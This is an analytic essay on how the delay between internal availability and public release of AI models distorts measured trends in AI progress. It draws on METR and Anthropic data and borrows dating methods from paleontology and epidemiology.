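Some benchmarks have ceilings that are not known in advance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looks for them by measuring how much scores differ among models from the same period. When the spread is close to zero, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the models. The paper also estimates where the best scores will level off. Its estimate for MMLU is 94%, close to the 93% limit implied by the test's faulty questions. For HumanEval, a programming test that had not yet saturated, the estimate is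 an impossible 104%. A fitted ceiling is therefore unreliable until scores have begun to level off.

Using a stricter standard can postpone the problem. In May 2026, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, and that there was still plenty of room to measure progress at 80%. METR has found very similar trends at the two levels, so a forecaster can follow the 80% figures for a while after the 50% figures become unreliable.

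Adding longer tasks also raises the ceiling, and METR added some in November 2026. But some of its new open-ended tasks were too hard to measure progress at the bottom of the scale. If every model scores zero, the scores don't distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that was nowhere close, and the trend is flat even if the models are improving. Newsroom America reported that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

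A ceiling can also make progress look too fast if a forecaster treats METR's uncertain estimates above it as ordinary measurements. In April 2026, Lee couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact. Later evidence supported a real acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR's November investigation used Anthropic's capabilities index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and so depends less on any one benchmark's ceiling. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express.

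### People who didn't finish the task

METR's human task times are also partly censored. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages only the successful attempts. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task would have taken that person more than ten hours, but METR leaves the attempt out of the average. This is the same mistake as averaging only the solved benchmarks, and it makes the tasks seem shorter than they are. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and relied on an expert's figure instead.

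*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task's true length is a third longer than METR recorded, all the time horizons rise by a third and the doubling time stays the same.

The doubling time could change more if the error grew or shrank with task length. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than an average professional. The time horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and progress would have been faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

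## How the lag distorts estimated rates of progress

To measure how fast AI is improving, forecasters usually plot scores against public dates and fit a line. If the true trend is steady, we can calculate how each kind of lag changes that line. In the examples below, the best time horizon any developer has achieved doubles every 4 months, so by month T it has doubled T/4 times. The forecaster sees a system from month T in month P = T + L, where L is the appearance lag.

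### A constant lag

A constant lag doesn't change the measured rate. If capability doubles every 4 months and every system appears 3 months late, the public frontier has gone through (P − 3)/4 doublings by month P, so it also doubles every 4 months.

The estimated level is too low, though. The best private system is three quarters of a doubling ahead of the best public one, so its time horizon is 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as long. If the best public model can do 20-hour tasks, some developer has a private model that can do 34-hour tasks. With a lag of seven months, like GPT-4's, the factor would be 3.4.

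Extending the line to predict when a 100-hour model will be public still gives the right date, as long as the lag stays the same.

### A lag that shrinks or grows

If the lag changes by g months for every month that passes, then L = L₀ + gT, where L₀ is the lag at the start, and

P = T + L = L₀ + (1 + g)T.

Two systems one doubling apart became available 4 months apart but appeared in public 4(1 + g) months apart, so the measured doubling time is the true one multiplied by 1 + g.

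Suppose the lag shrinks from 7 months to 1 over three years, so that g is −6/36, while the frontier doubles every 4 months, or nine times in all. The public sees the starting level in month 7 and the final level in month 37, so the nine doublings appear to take 30 months, or 3.3 months each. Progress looks 20% faster than it was. If the lag instead grows from 1 month to 7, the public sees the same nine doublings over 42 months, or one every 4.7 months, and progress looks 14% slower than it was.

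The error can't be detected from the scores, because the points still lie on a straight line. If the lag had held steady at seven months before it began to shrink, the chart would bend upward at that point, just as it would if research had accelerated. It would bend back once the lag settled at one month. Lags can't shrink forever, so any apparent speedup they produce is temporary. The error also matters less over longer periods. A six-month fall in the lag makes progress look 20% too fast over three years but only 5% too fast over ten.

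If every company instead cut its lag from seven months to one on the same day, six months' worth of systems would come out at once. The public frontier would jump by one and a half doublings, to 2.8 times its previous level, and then keep growing at the old rate.

Statistical tests for acceleration can't distinguish these patterns from real changes in progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several shapes of trend. One is a line with one bend, which is kept only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Another fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, so that both the level and the slope can change. A gradual fall in lags could produce the bend, and a sudden fall could produce the change of level if it coincided with the first reasoning models.

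The lag at the frontier can also shrink without any company changing its publishing habits. Suppose several companies reach each level at the same time, and each takes anywhere from 0 to 6 months to publish, with every delay equally likely. The public frontier moves when the first company publishes, which takes 3 months on average with one company and 1 month with five. If the number of companies rose from one to five over three years, the estimated doubling time would be about 3.8 months.

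A changing mix of companies has had a similar effect on revenue figures. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose. Progress on a capability chart could appear to speed up in the same way if companies that publish quickly supply a growing share of the points.

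### Lags that vary at random

One company may publish after a week and another after eight months, for reasons that have nothing to do with how good their systems are. If lags are random in this sense, the slope of the fitted line is the true slope multiplied by

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(L)),

where Var(T) is the variance of the availability dates and Var(L) is the variance of the lags. This fraction is less than one, so progress looks too slow. The earliest points on the chart tend to be early systems with short lags, and the latest points tend to be late systems with long lags. The lags therefore stretch out the dates without adding anything to the scores.

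If the lags have a standard deviation of 3 months, their variance is 9 square months. The variance of dates spread evenly over a period is one-twelfth of the square of the period's length.

| Period in which systems became available | Var(T) | Fraction of the true slope | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 0.57 | 7.0 months |
| 2 years | 48 | 0.84 | 4.75 months |
| 6 years | 432 | 0.98 | 4.1 months |

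The bias is negligible over six years but serious over one. Someone who compared the latest year's systems with those of the previous five years could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

However, the formula assumes that the dataset contains every system that became available in the period, however late it appeared. Forecasters more often collect the systems that *appeared* between two dates. If developers had been producing systems at a steady rate since long before the first date, the lags at the start of the chart are on average the same as those at the end. The errors are then unrelated to the recorded dates, as with the Berkson errors from year-only dates, and the slope is right. Real datasets usually fall between these cases because they begin when a company or a field did, so the true bias is smaller than in the table.

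Plotting only the record-breaking systems also reduces the distortion. A system that comes out eight months late has usually been overtaken by then, so it doesn't set a record. Systems that set records therefore have shorter lags than average, and a forecaster who subtracts the average lag from their release dates will date them too early.

### Seeing a change of pace late

Right truncation, the absence of systems that haven't yet appeared publicly, doesn't affect the estimated slope while progress is steady, but it delays evidence of any change in the rate.

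Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to two in month 0, so progress becomes twice as fast. Developers finish a new best system every two months and publish each one three months later. The last column shows how fast the public frontier has risen since month 0, compared with the old rate.

| Months since the change | Systems finished since then | Of those, how many are public | Apparent speedup |
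|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 24 | 12 | 10 | 1.9 |

The estimate is too low because the systems released publicly in the first three months still come from the slower period. A forecaster could avoid this by putting the bend in month 3, where it occurs on the public chart, but would have few points to locate it. If scores typically scatter by half a doubling around the line, the new slope has a standard error as large as the change when estimated from the single public system in month 6. With the four systems in month 12, the standard error is less than a fifth of the change.

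The faster pace also widens the gap between the best private and public systems. A three-month lag used to equal three quarters of a doubling, and after the change it equals one and a half. In month 6 the best private system would have 2.8 times the time horizon of the best public one, up from 1.7, while the public record would contain only one sign of the change.

### Introduced species

Ecologists face a similar lag. They want to know whether people are bringing foreign species into a region faster than before, but they only know when someone first noticed each species. Solow and Costello showed in 2004 that the rate of discoveries can increase even when the rate of introductions does not.

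In an invented example, ten foreign species arrive in a bay every year, starting in year 1, and each undiscovered species has a 10% chance of being noticed in any year. Biologists find one new species in year 1, about four in year 5, between six and seven in year 10 and nearly nine in year 20. Discoveries increase because undiscovered species accumulate, even though the arrival rate and the biologists' efforts stay the same.

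If the biologists could date the arrival of each species they had found, they would get the opposite impression. Arrivals would seem to have fallen sharply, because the biologists would have found nearly all the species that arrived in the early years but only one of the ten that arrived in the latest year.

In AI, the effect applies to counts of systems, such as the number of models each year that can do some task. It doesn't by itself steepen a line fitted to scores. It is also likely to be brief, since AI lags are mostly measured in months. If unpublished systems came out at a steady rate with an average lag of three months, the monthly count would reach 98% of its final level within a year. The effect could last much longer for work that organizations keep secret for decades, as GCHQ did with cryptography.

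### How much faster was Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a measured acceleration can depend on one date. Anthropic measured the model with its capabilities index, AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, the company fits one straight line before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

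For Mythos Preview, Anthropic got a ratio of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where it put the breakpoint. That is a huge difference for a choice with no obviously right answer, but simple arithmetic can explain it. According to the company's later model card for Opus 4.7, its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. At the old rate, 5.8 points takes 5.1 months. If the new line begins D months before the announcement, and its only new point is Mythos Preview, the model has made D + 5.1 months' worth of progress in D months:

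ratio = 1 + 5.1/D.

This gives a ratio of 1.86 for a breakpoint about six months before the announcement and 4.28 for one about seven weeks before. The score jumps by the same amount in both cases, but the ratio depends on whether the extra 5.1 months of progress took half a year or less than two months. Anthropic's actual fits use more models, so its breakpoints may not have been exactly at these points.

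The formula also shows what happens if a forecaster dates Mythos Preview by its first internal use, on 24 February, but leaves the earlier models at their release dates:

| Where the new line begins | Mythos Preview at its announcement, 7 April | Mythos Preview at its first internal use, 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| 6 months before the announcement | 1.9 | 2.4 |
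| 12 months before the announcement | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The top right figure, 11.4, is absurd because it is based on a gap of 19 days between the two models instead of 61. Over a year, the same 42-day error increases the ratio by only about 13%.

Even a consistent rule leaves a lot to chance. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog post about the jump, warns that Mythos Preview might be an outlier and that Anthropic could easily have announced it much earlier or later. If the company had done exactly the same research but published nothing until 9 June, when it launched Fable 5, the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have been 1.7 instead of 3.6.

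It was also unclear whether the jump would last. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Anthropic might have got a one-time gain from training a larger model than before, and pointed out that Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving. The best evidence would have been the company's next few leading models, which the public couldn't see.

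### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published some of that evidence in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on how it trained its models, and interviews with about 15 key staff. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), so the scores are Anthropic's own.

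METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included new unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that benchmark progress over the past year equalled that from October 2023 to October 2025.

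These internal models also helped show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or part of a change in the rate of progress. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. After a one-time jump, later models would have followed a line parallel to the old trend, but the gap between them and that trend kept growing.

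Models 2, 3 and 4 and the unreleased model from 2022 have no release dates, so METR used the day each became available to most Anthropic employees, according to Brinsa. That date is sensible for the company's staff, although a smaller group must have used each model sooner.

Adding these models could have raised the estimate for either of two reasons, which have opposite implications. The first is that 1.7 was too low because it left out the newest systems. In the example above, where the true pace doubled, a forecaster with a three-month lag would measure a speedup of 1.75 after a year. Including the unpublished systems at their availability dates would give the correct figure, 2. If this is what happened at Anthropic, 1.9 is the better estimate.

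The 1.9 figure may be too high because the chart may mix two kinds of date. If METR dated the released models by release and the newest ones by staff access, the newest points mark an earlier stage of development than the older ones. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made 22.8 months' worth of progress in 12 months. If the newest model would have come out 42 days after staff got it, as Mythos Preview did, the comparable period is 13.4 months and the ratio is 1.7. With a three-month lag, the ratio would be 1.5. These figures are rough because they use only the two ends of the line, but the possible error is as large as the difference between METR's estimate and the system card's. If METR dated the released models by staff access too, this problem doesn't arise.

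Even in the worst case, lags can't explain most of the acceleration. For a steady trend to look 1.9 times as fast over a year, the lag would have to shrink by 10.8 months during that year. The lag would have had to be at least that long in October 2025, longer than any known lag for a Claude model. Even for the trend to look 1.5 times as fast, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the lag would have to shrink by six months.

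Other assumptions affect the estimate more. Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The main result is therefore much less certain than its interval suggests.

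The earlier rate may also be a poor basis for comparison. According to Infobae, METR thought Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved at real work. If Anthropic's unreleased model from 2022 was already as good as its first public model, the earlier line would start sooner at the same height, so its slope would be lower.

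Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the earlier pace, comparing October 2026 with the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and its best guess was that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80% of it. 80,000 Hours adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

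Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so seeing everything wouldn't have settled the matter.

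The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the reason for the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. A change of dates that moves the estimate from 1.9 to 1.7 shifts it by twice the distance between 1.9 and the threshold. It also matters whether the earlier rate was unusually slow, since the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate.

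The public also learned about the acceleration late. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and the company said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, nearly four months after that date.

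### Changing the test or the starting year

Changing the test can alter a measured rate as much as a realistic lag can. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR described progress as 20% more rapid, but a doubling time about 21% shorter means a rate about 26% higher. Part of the change may come from the choice of models, since METR re-estimated fewer than half of them.

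The old estimate of the doubling time had a confidence interval of 129 to 211 days and the new one 107 to 161, so each estimate is roughly compatible with the other's interval. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 made a bigger difference than changing the tasks. It shortened the doubling time on the new tasks from 131 days to 89.

| What differs | Effect on the measured rate of progress |
|---|---|
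| Lag shrinks from 7 months to 1 over three years | 20% too fast |
| Lag grows from 1 month to 7 over three years | 14% too slow |
| Random lags with a standard deviation of 3 months, over two years | up to 16% too slow |
| Anthropic's newest models at staff-access dates, older ones at release dates | about 12% too fast, with a 42-day lag |
| METR's new tasks instead of its old ones, since 2023 | 26% faster |
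| METR's trend from 2024 instead of 2023, on the new tasks | 48% faster |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty in AECI | a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9 |

Lags are therefore a moderate source of error. They matter most when a forecaster is looking for a small change in the rate, or has only a year or two of data.

METR's trend since 2023 may be distorted in this way. It starts with GPT-4, which had a lag of about seven months, and ends with models such as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If the lag had shrunk to one month by then, the progress that appeared in public over 32 months took developers about 38 months to make. The true doubling time would be about 155 days instead of 131 on the new tasks, and about 196 days instead of 165 on the old ones.

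METR's doubling time for the whole period from 2019 was 196 days on both the old and new tasks. If lags had also been seven months in 2019, the same correction would lengthen it to about 210 days. Shrinking lags would then account for more than half of the apparent speedup after 2023 on the old tasks, but most of the speedup would remain on the new ones.

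## Estimating the earlier date and correcting for missing systems

We could correct METR's trend for GPT-4's lag only because OpenAI had disclosed when it finished training the model. For most systems, forecasters have to estimate the lag from indirect evidence. Researchers who study fossils, stone tools and epidemics have similar problems. Forecasters can borrow their methods, although AI companies' behavior violates some of the assumptions behind them.

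### Repeated sightings

The oldest known fossil of a species is unlikely to come from its first member to live in the area. *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates* (Strauss and Sadler, 1989) works out how much earlier the species could have arrived. If there are long gaps between its fossils, there could easily be another long gap between its arrival and its oldest known fossil.

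Their formula needs only the number of finds, n, and the time between the first and the last, R. It assumes that finds occur at random throughout the period in which the species lived there. With confidence C, the species then arrived at most

R[(1 − C)^(−1/(n−1)) − 1]

before the first find. For an AI capability, a find would be a public record of a system that has it. Ten records over 9 years give a 95% limit of about 3.6 years before the first record.

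The formula comes from considering the period between arrival and the last find. The other n − 1 finds are equally likely to be anywhere in this period. Suppose we extend the observed range backwards by a fraction a of its length. The extension is too short only if all n − 1 finds fall after the first a/(1 + a) of the period, which has a probability of (1 + a)^(−(n−1)). Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for a gives the formula.

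For a single best estimate, Strauss and Sadler add one average gap, R/(n − 1), before the first find. The table shows both results for a record that covers 9 years.

| Finds | Best estimate of the missing time | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 years | 171 years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 31 years |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 3.6 years |
| 20 | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 50 | 2 months | 7 months |

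A limit of 171 years is useless for software. The paper also has a Bayesian version that lets users rule out some dates in advance, such as those before computers existed.

Marshall (1990), in *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges*, names the two most important assumptions as that the finds are random and that people have searched equally hard throughout the range. Randomness is fairly easy to test, because the gaps between random finds have a standard deviation about as large as their average. Strauss and Sadler found that this was roughly true of ammonites on Seymour Island, off Antarctica. When Sadler later searched more thoroughly near the top of the ammonites' range, he found some above the previous limits, as expected if the known ranges were too short.

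The sightings must also be independent. *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges* defines n as the number of independently sampled layers with fossils, so three papers about the same program should count as one sighting. If the ten records in the example were five pairs, each about one program, the 95% limit would rise from 3.6 to 10 years.

### The first stone tools

Strauss and Sadler's formula doesn't account for how the finds between the first and last are spaced. But if finds get rarer towards the start of a record, more of the start is probably missing. *Optimal linear estimation*, which David Roberts and Andrew Solow proposed in 2003 for dating extinctions, takes this into account. *Statistical Inference of Earlier Origins for the First Flaked Stone Technologies* (Key, Roberts and Jarić, 2021) applied it in reverse to estimate when human ancestors began making certain stone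 tools.

The method uses only the earliest records, usually ten. Whatever the full record looks like, its earliest dates approximately follow a Weibull distribution, and their spacing gives an estimate of the distribution's shape. The estimated origin is a weighted sum of the ten dates, with weights that add up to one. The latest of the ten can have a negative weight, so the estimate can be earlier than the first record.

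Two invented records show the difference. Each has ten sightings over 9 years, so Strauss and Sadler's method gives the same answer for both.

| Years after the first sighting | Strauss and Sadler: best estimate and 95% limit | Optimal linear estimation: best estimate and 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 year, 3.6 years | 1.5 years, 5.8 years |
| 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7.5, 8, 8.3, 8.7, 9 | 1 year, 3.6 years | 5 years, 20 years |

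Key and colleagues applied the method to the simple flaked tools called Oldowan and the later Acheulean tools, which include handaxes. They estimated that the Oldowan began 2.617 to 2.644 million years ago, which is 36,000 to 63,000 years before the oldest tools then known. They estimated that the Acheulean began 1.815 to 1.823 million years ago, at least 55,000 years before its oldest known tools. The 95% limits extended as far back as 2.83 million years ago for the Oldowan and 1.99 million for the Acheulean.

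Each estimate is a range because the sites' own dates are uncertain. Key and colleagues ran the method once with a central date for each site, then 10,000 times with dates drawn at random around it. If two layers at one site had overlapping date ranges, they counted only the older one to keep the data independent. They couldn't use the method on an even older kind of tool, the Lomekwian, because archaeologists had found it at only one site.

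The Oldowan estimate soon moved earlier because of a single discovery, a set of Oldowan tools at Nyayanga in Kenya that were between 2.595 and 3.032 million years old. After adding the site, Key and Proffitt (2023), in *Revising the oldest Oldowan*, preferred estimates of 3.02 and 3.18 million years, both well before the earlier 95% limits. Those limits allowed for chance in which sites had been found, but they assumed that the known sites were a fair sample. Nyayanga extended the known range of early flake tools by more than 1,300 kilometers, so the older sample may have been missing a whole region.

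### Why software is a poor fit

Public releases of AI systems usually break the assumptions of both methods, and often there are too few releases. If the first three systems to pass a test came out over a span of one year, Strauss and Sadler's 95% limit would be three and a half years before the first release.

Companies also choose when to release a system. In the fossil record, the gap before the first find has the same cause as the later gaps, but secrecy at GCHQ caused the gap before the first public record of RSA encryption. Suppose ten independent papers on the method had appeared at random over the three years from April 1977. The 95% limit would have been early 1976, but Clifford Cocks had worked out the method at GCHQ in November 1973. The limit would have been too late because academic papers contain no information about how long an intelligence agency can keep a secret.

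Releases also aren't independent, because competitors copy each other. Once one company shows that something is possible, several others may do it within months. Strauss and Sadler's formula then gives an extension that is too short, because many sightings fall within a short time. Optimal linear estimation may give one that is too long, because the sightings are much sparser at the start. If the two methods disagree widely, copying is a likely reason.

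These methods are better suited to old programs that we know about only because a few magazines or tapes happened to survive, since nobody timed their survival for commercial reasons. Even then, the forecaster would have to allow for more magazines surviving from some periods than from others.

### Subtracting a range of lags

A more direct approach uses lags from systems for which both dates later became known. Since T = P − L, the forecaster can subtract these lags from a new system's public appearance date to estimate the earlier date. The lags should all start from the same kind of availability date, such as the day most of the developer's staff got access.

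Suppose the known lags are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 months, and a new model appears on 1 December. Subtracting the average lag of 3 months gives 1 September. Subtracting each of the five lags gives dates from 1 May to 1 November, with one chance in five that the developer already had the model on 1 May. Someone who used only the average would wrongly rule out the model as the cause of an event in June.

The whole distribution of lags matters even more when dating the first of several systems. If five developers announced equally good models on 1 December, and their lags were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one had its model by 1 May.

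For a trend, however, subtracting a random lag from each system's date can make the estimate worse, because the subtracted lags don't match the true ones. This adds more error to the dates and flattens the line. In the earlier two-year example, random lags with a standard deviation of 3 months reduced the slope to 84% of its true value. Subtracting a second set of random lags would reduce it to 73%. It is better to subtract the average lag from every date, which leaves the slope unchanged, and to test separately how the slope would change if the lags had grown or shrunk over time.

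The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since they leave out lags that haven't ended yet. Suppose lags are spread evenly between 0 and 12 months. Among systems that developers finished at a steady rate over the past year, those already public would have an average lag of 4 months, compared with 6 for all of them. A forecaster can avoid this bias by using only systems that developers finished at least a year ago. But those lags may be out of date, particularly if competition has since shortened lags, as Shlegeris thinks it has.

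Lags may now be getting longer again. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that OpenAI has added safety requirements that could slow its future releases, and that Anthropic says it may hold models back even at a commercial cost. Lags from 2025 could therefore be too short to apply to models released in 2027.

Later disclosures can also change the start of a lag. Based on press reports, the lag for o1's basic method was at least ten months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since written in *An Alien Mind* that the company got its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, which makes the lag about fourteen months. These were research results, not a model that staff could use for everyday work, so the longer figure belongs only in a list of lags that start from the first convincing result.

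### Counting the systems that haven't appeared

Epidemiologists often have to judge whether an outbreak is growing while many recent cases are still unreported. They correct for the missing cases using past reporting delays. If 60% of cases normally reach them within three months, they divide the number of known cases from three months ago by 0.6.

The same correction works for right truncation. If 60% of systems appear within three months of becoming available, and 12 of those that became available three months ago have appeared, there were probably about 20 in all, and about eight have yet to appear. The table shows the correction for several months, with invented figures.

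| Months since the systems became available | Share that normally appear by then | Seen so far | Estimated total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95% | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 80% | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 30% | 6 | 20 | 7 |

The corrected total is steady, so the fall in raw counts from 19 to 6 does not mean that developers were producing fewer systems. The most recent estimate is the least certain, because counting one more or one fewer system would change it by more than three.

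To use this correction, the forecaster must know when each visible system became available. Doctors usually know when a patient fell ill, but AI companies rarely disclose when their staff first had access to a model. The correction is therefore more practical for delays between publication and entry in a database, because both dates are recorded. For example, Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models to its database. Someone with archived copies could measure those delays and correct the recent counts.

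If the forecaster estimates the normal shares from recent systems, they come out too high because the systems that are slow to appear are missing. One solution is to estimate the shares in steps. The forecaster first uses older systems to estimate what fraction of those that appeared within twelve months appeared within six. The forecaster then adds slightly newer systems to estimate what fraction of those that appeared within six months appeared within three. Multiplying the two fractions gives the share of the twelve-month total that appears within three months.

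Even a perfect correction covers only systems that will eventually appear. If a quarter of all systems stay secret forever, the 20 in the example are three quarters of a total of about 27.

The correction also doesn't show how good the hidden systems are. If the eight missing systems were similar to the 12 visible ones, there would be a 40% chance that the best of the 20 was still hidden. But developers may hold back their strongest models for longer, or may abandon weak ones without publishing them. Business Today, citing Axios, reports that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than their public ones. If so, giving the missing systems the average score of the visible ones would put the frontier too low.

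The best remedy is for developers to publish scores for unreleased models. OpenAI did something like this in November 2026 with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives its internal measurements of how well its models predict text, starting with GPT-3.5. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, its graph includes the company's next internal model, which is well ahead of GPT-6.2.

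This measure is a limited guide to the frontier because it covers only pretraining. thezvi points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The graph is good evidence that OpenAI has a better pretrained model than the public can use, but it doesn't show how long a task that model could complete.

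### Checks that don't need a model of the lag

A forecaster who doesn't trust any of these corrections can still test how much the dates matter by refitting the trend with the earliest and latest plausible dates. Moving every system to its earliest date may hardly change the slope, because all the points move together. To find the limits on the rate, the forecaster has to move the old and new systems in opposite directions.

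Suppose a chart shows six doublings over 24 months, and any system's lag could be between one month and seven.

| Lag of the oldest system | Lag of the newest system | Time the six doublings really took | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 24 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 30 months | 5 months |

The doubling time is therefore between three and five months. If the chart covered 18 doublings over six years, the same lags would give a range of 3.7 to 4.3 months. Both ranges assume the worst case, in which the lag changes by the largest plausible amount between the start and end of the chart. Lags don't usually change that much.

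Key and Proffitt ran a similar check on Nyayanga. Using the site's latest possible date, they estimated that the Oldowan began 2.622 million years ago, almost the same as in the 2021 study. Using its earliest possible date, they estimated 3.436 million years ago. A more precise date for the site would have narrowed this range, but better statistics would have helped little.

Another check is to use one kind of date throughout. For Anthropic's models, a forecaster could fit one trend to release dates, leaving out the unreleased models, and another to the dates when staff got access. If both trends showed a similar speedup, mixing the two kinds of date couldn't have caused it. Where the staff-access dates of older models are unknown, the forecaster can subtract a low and a high estimate of the lag from their release dates and report both results.

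Another useful check on the main estimate is to fit the trend without the latest three months, and again without the latest six. If the result changes a lot, it depends heavily on the period with the least complete data. It could still be right, because leaving out six months would also hide a real acceleration that began four months ago. For that reason, these fits shouldn't replace the main estimate.

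A more informative test uses old copies of a dataset. A forecaster can fit the trend to the data as they stood a year ago, then fit it to today's data for the same period. The difference shows how much late additions changed the earlier estimate. For example, anyone who saved METR's results at the end of April 2026 could see how much the trend changed when METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May.

### Dates that developers could disclose

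Most of these corrections would be unnecessary if developers published a few more dates for each version of a model.

| Date | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| End of pretraining | roughly when researchers could first judge the new model |
| First use by any employee | when a small group could use it |
| Access for most employees | the availability date for staff |
| Last test that the best internal version failed | the earliest date the developer could have gained the capability |
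| First test that an internal version passed | the latest date the developer could have gained it |
| Access for outside testers and selected customers | when each group could use it |
| Public access, and any later suspension | when ordinary users could use it |
| Decision not to release the model | that the model will never appear, and isn't just late |

The last failed test would be especially useful because it sets an upper limit on the lag. A failure in March and a success in May would narrow the date to a two-month window, even if the model came out the following year.

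Developers have a reason not to publish these dates, which would show competitors how quickly each company works. OpenAI acknowledged a similar drawback when it published its internal measurements, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. If every company published its dates a year late, competitors would learn little about one another's current models, but forecasters would have an accurate record of past lags. The record would have to include models that were never released, or it would still omit systems like program D.

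California already requires companies to report on some models they use internally. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law is meant to produce evidence about the risks of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose those risks while letting the government verify their claims, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

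AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

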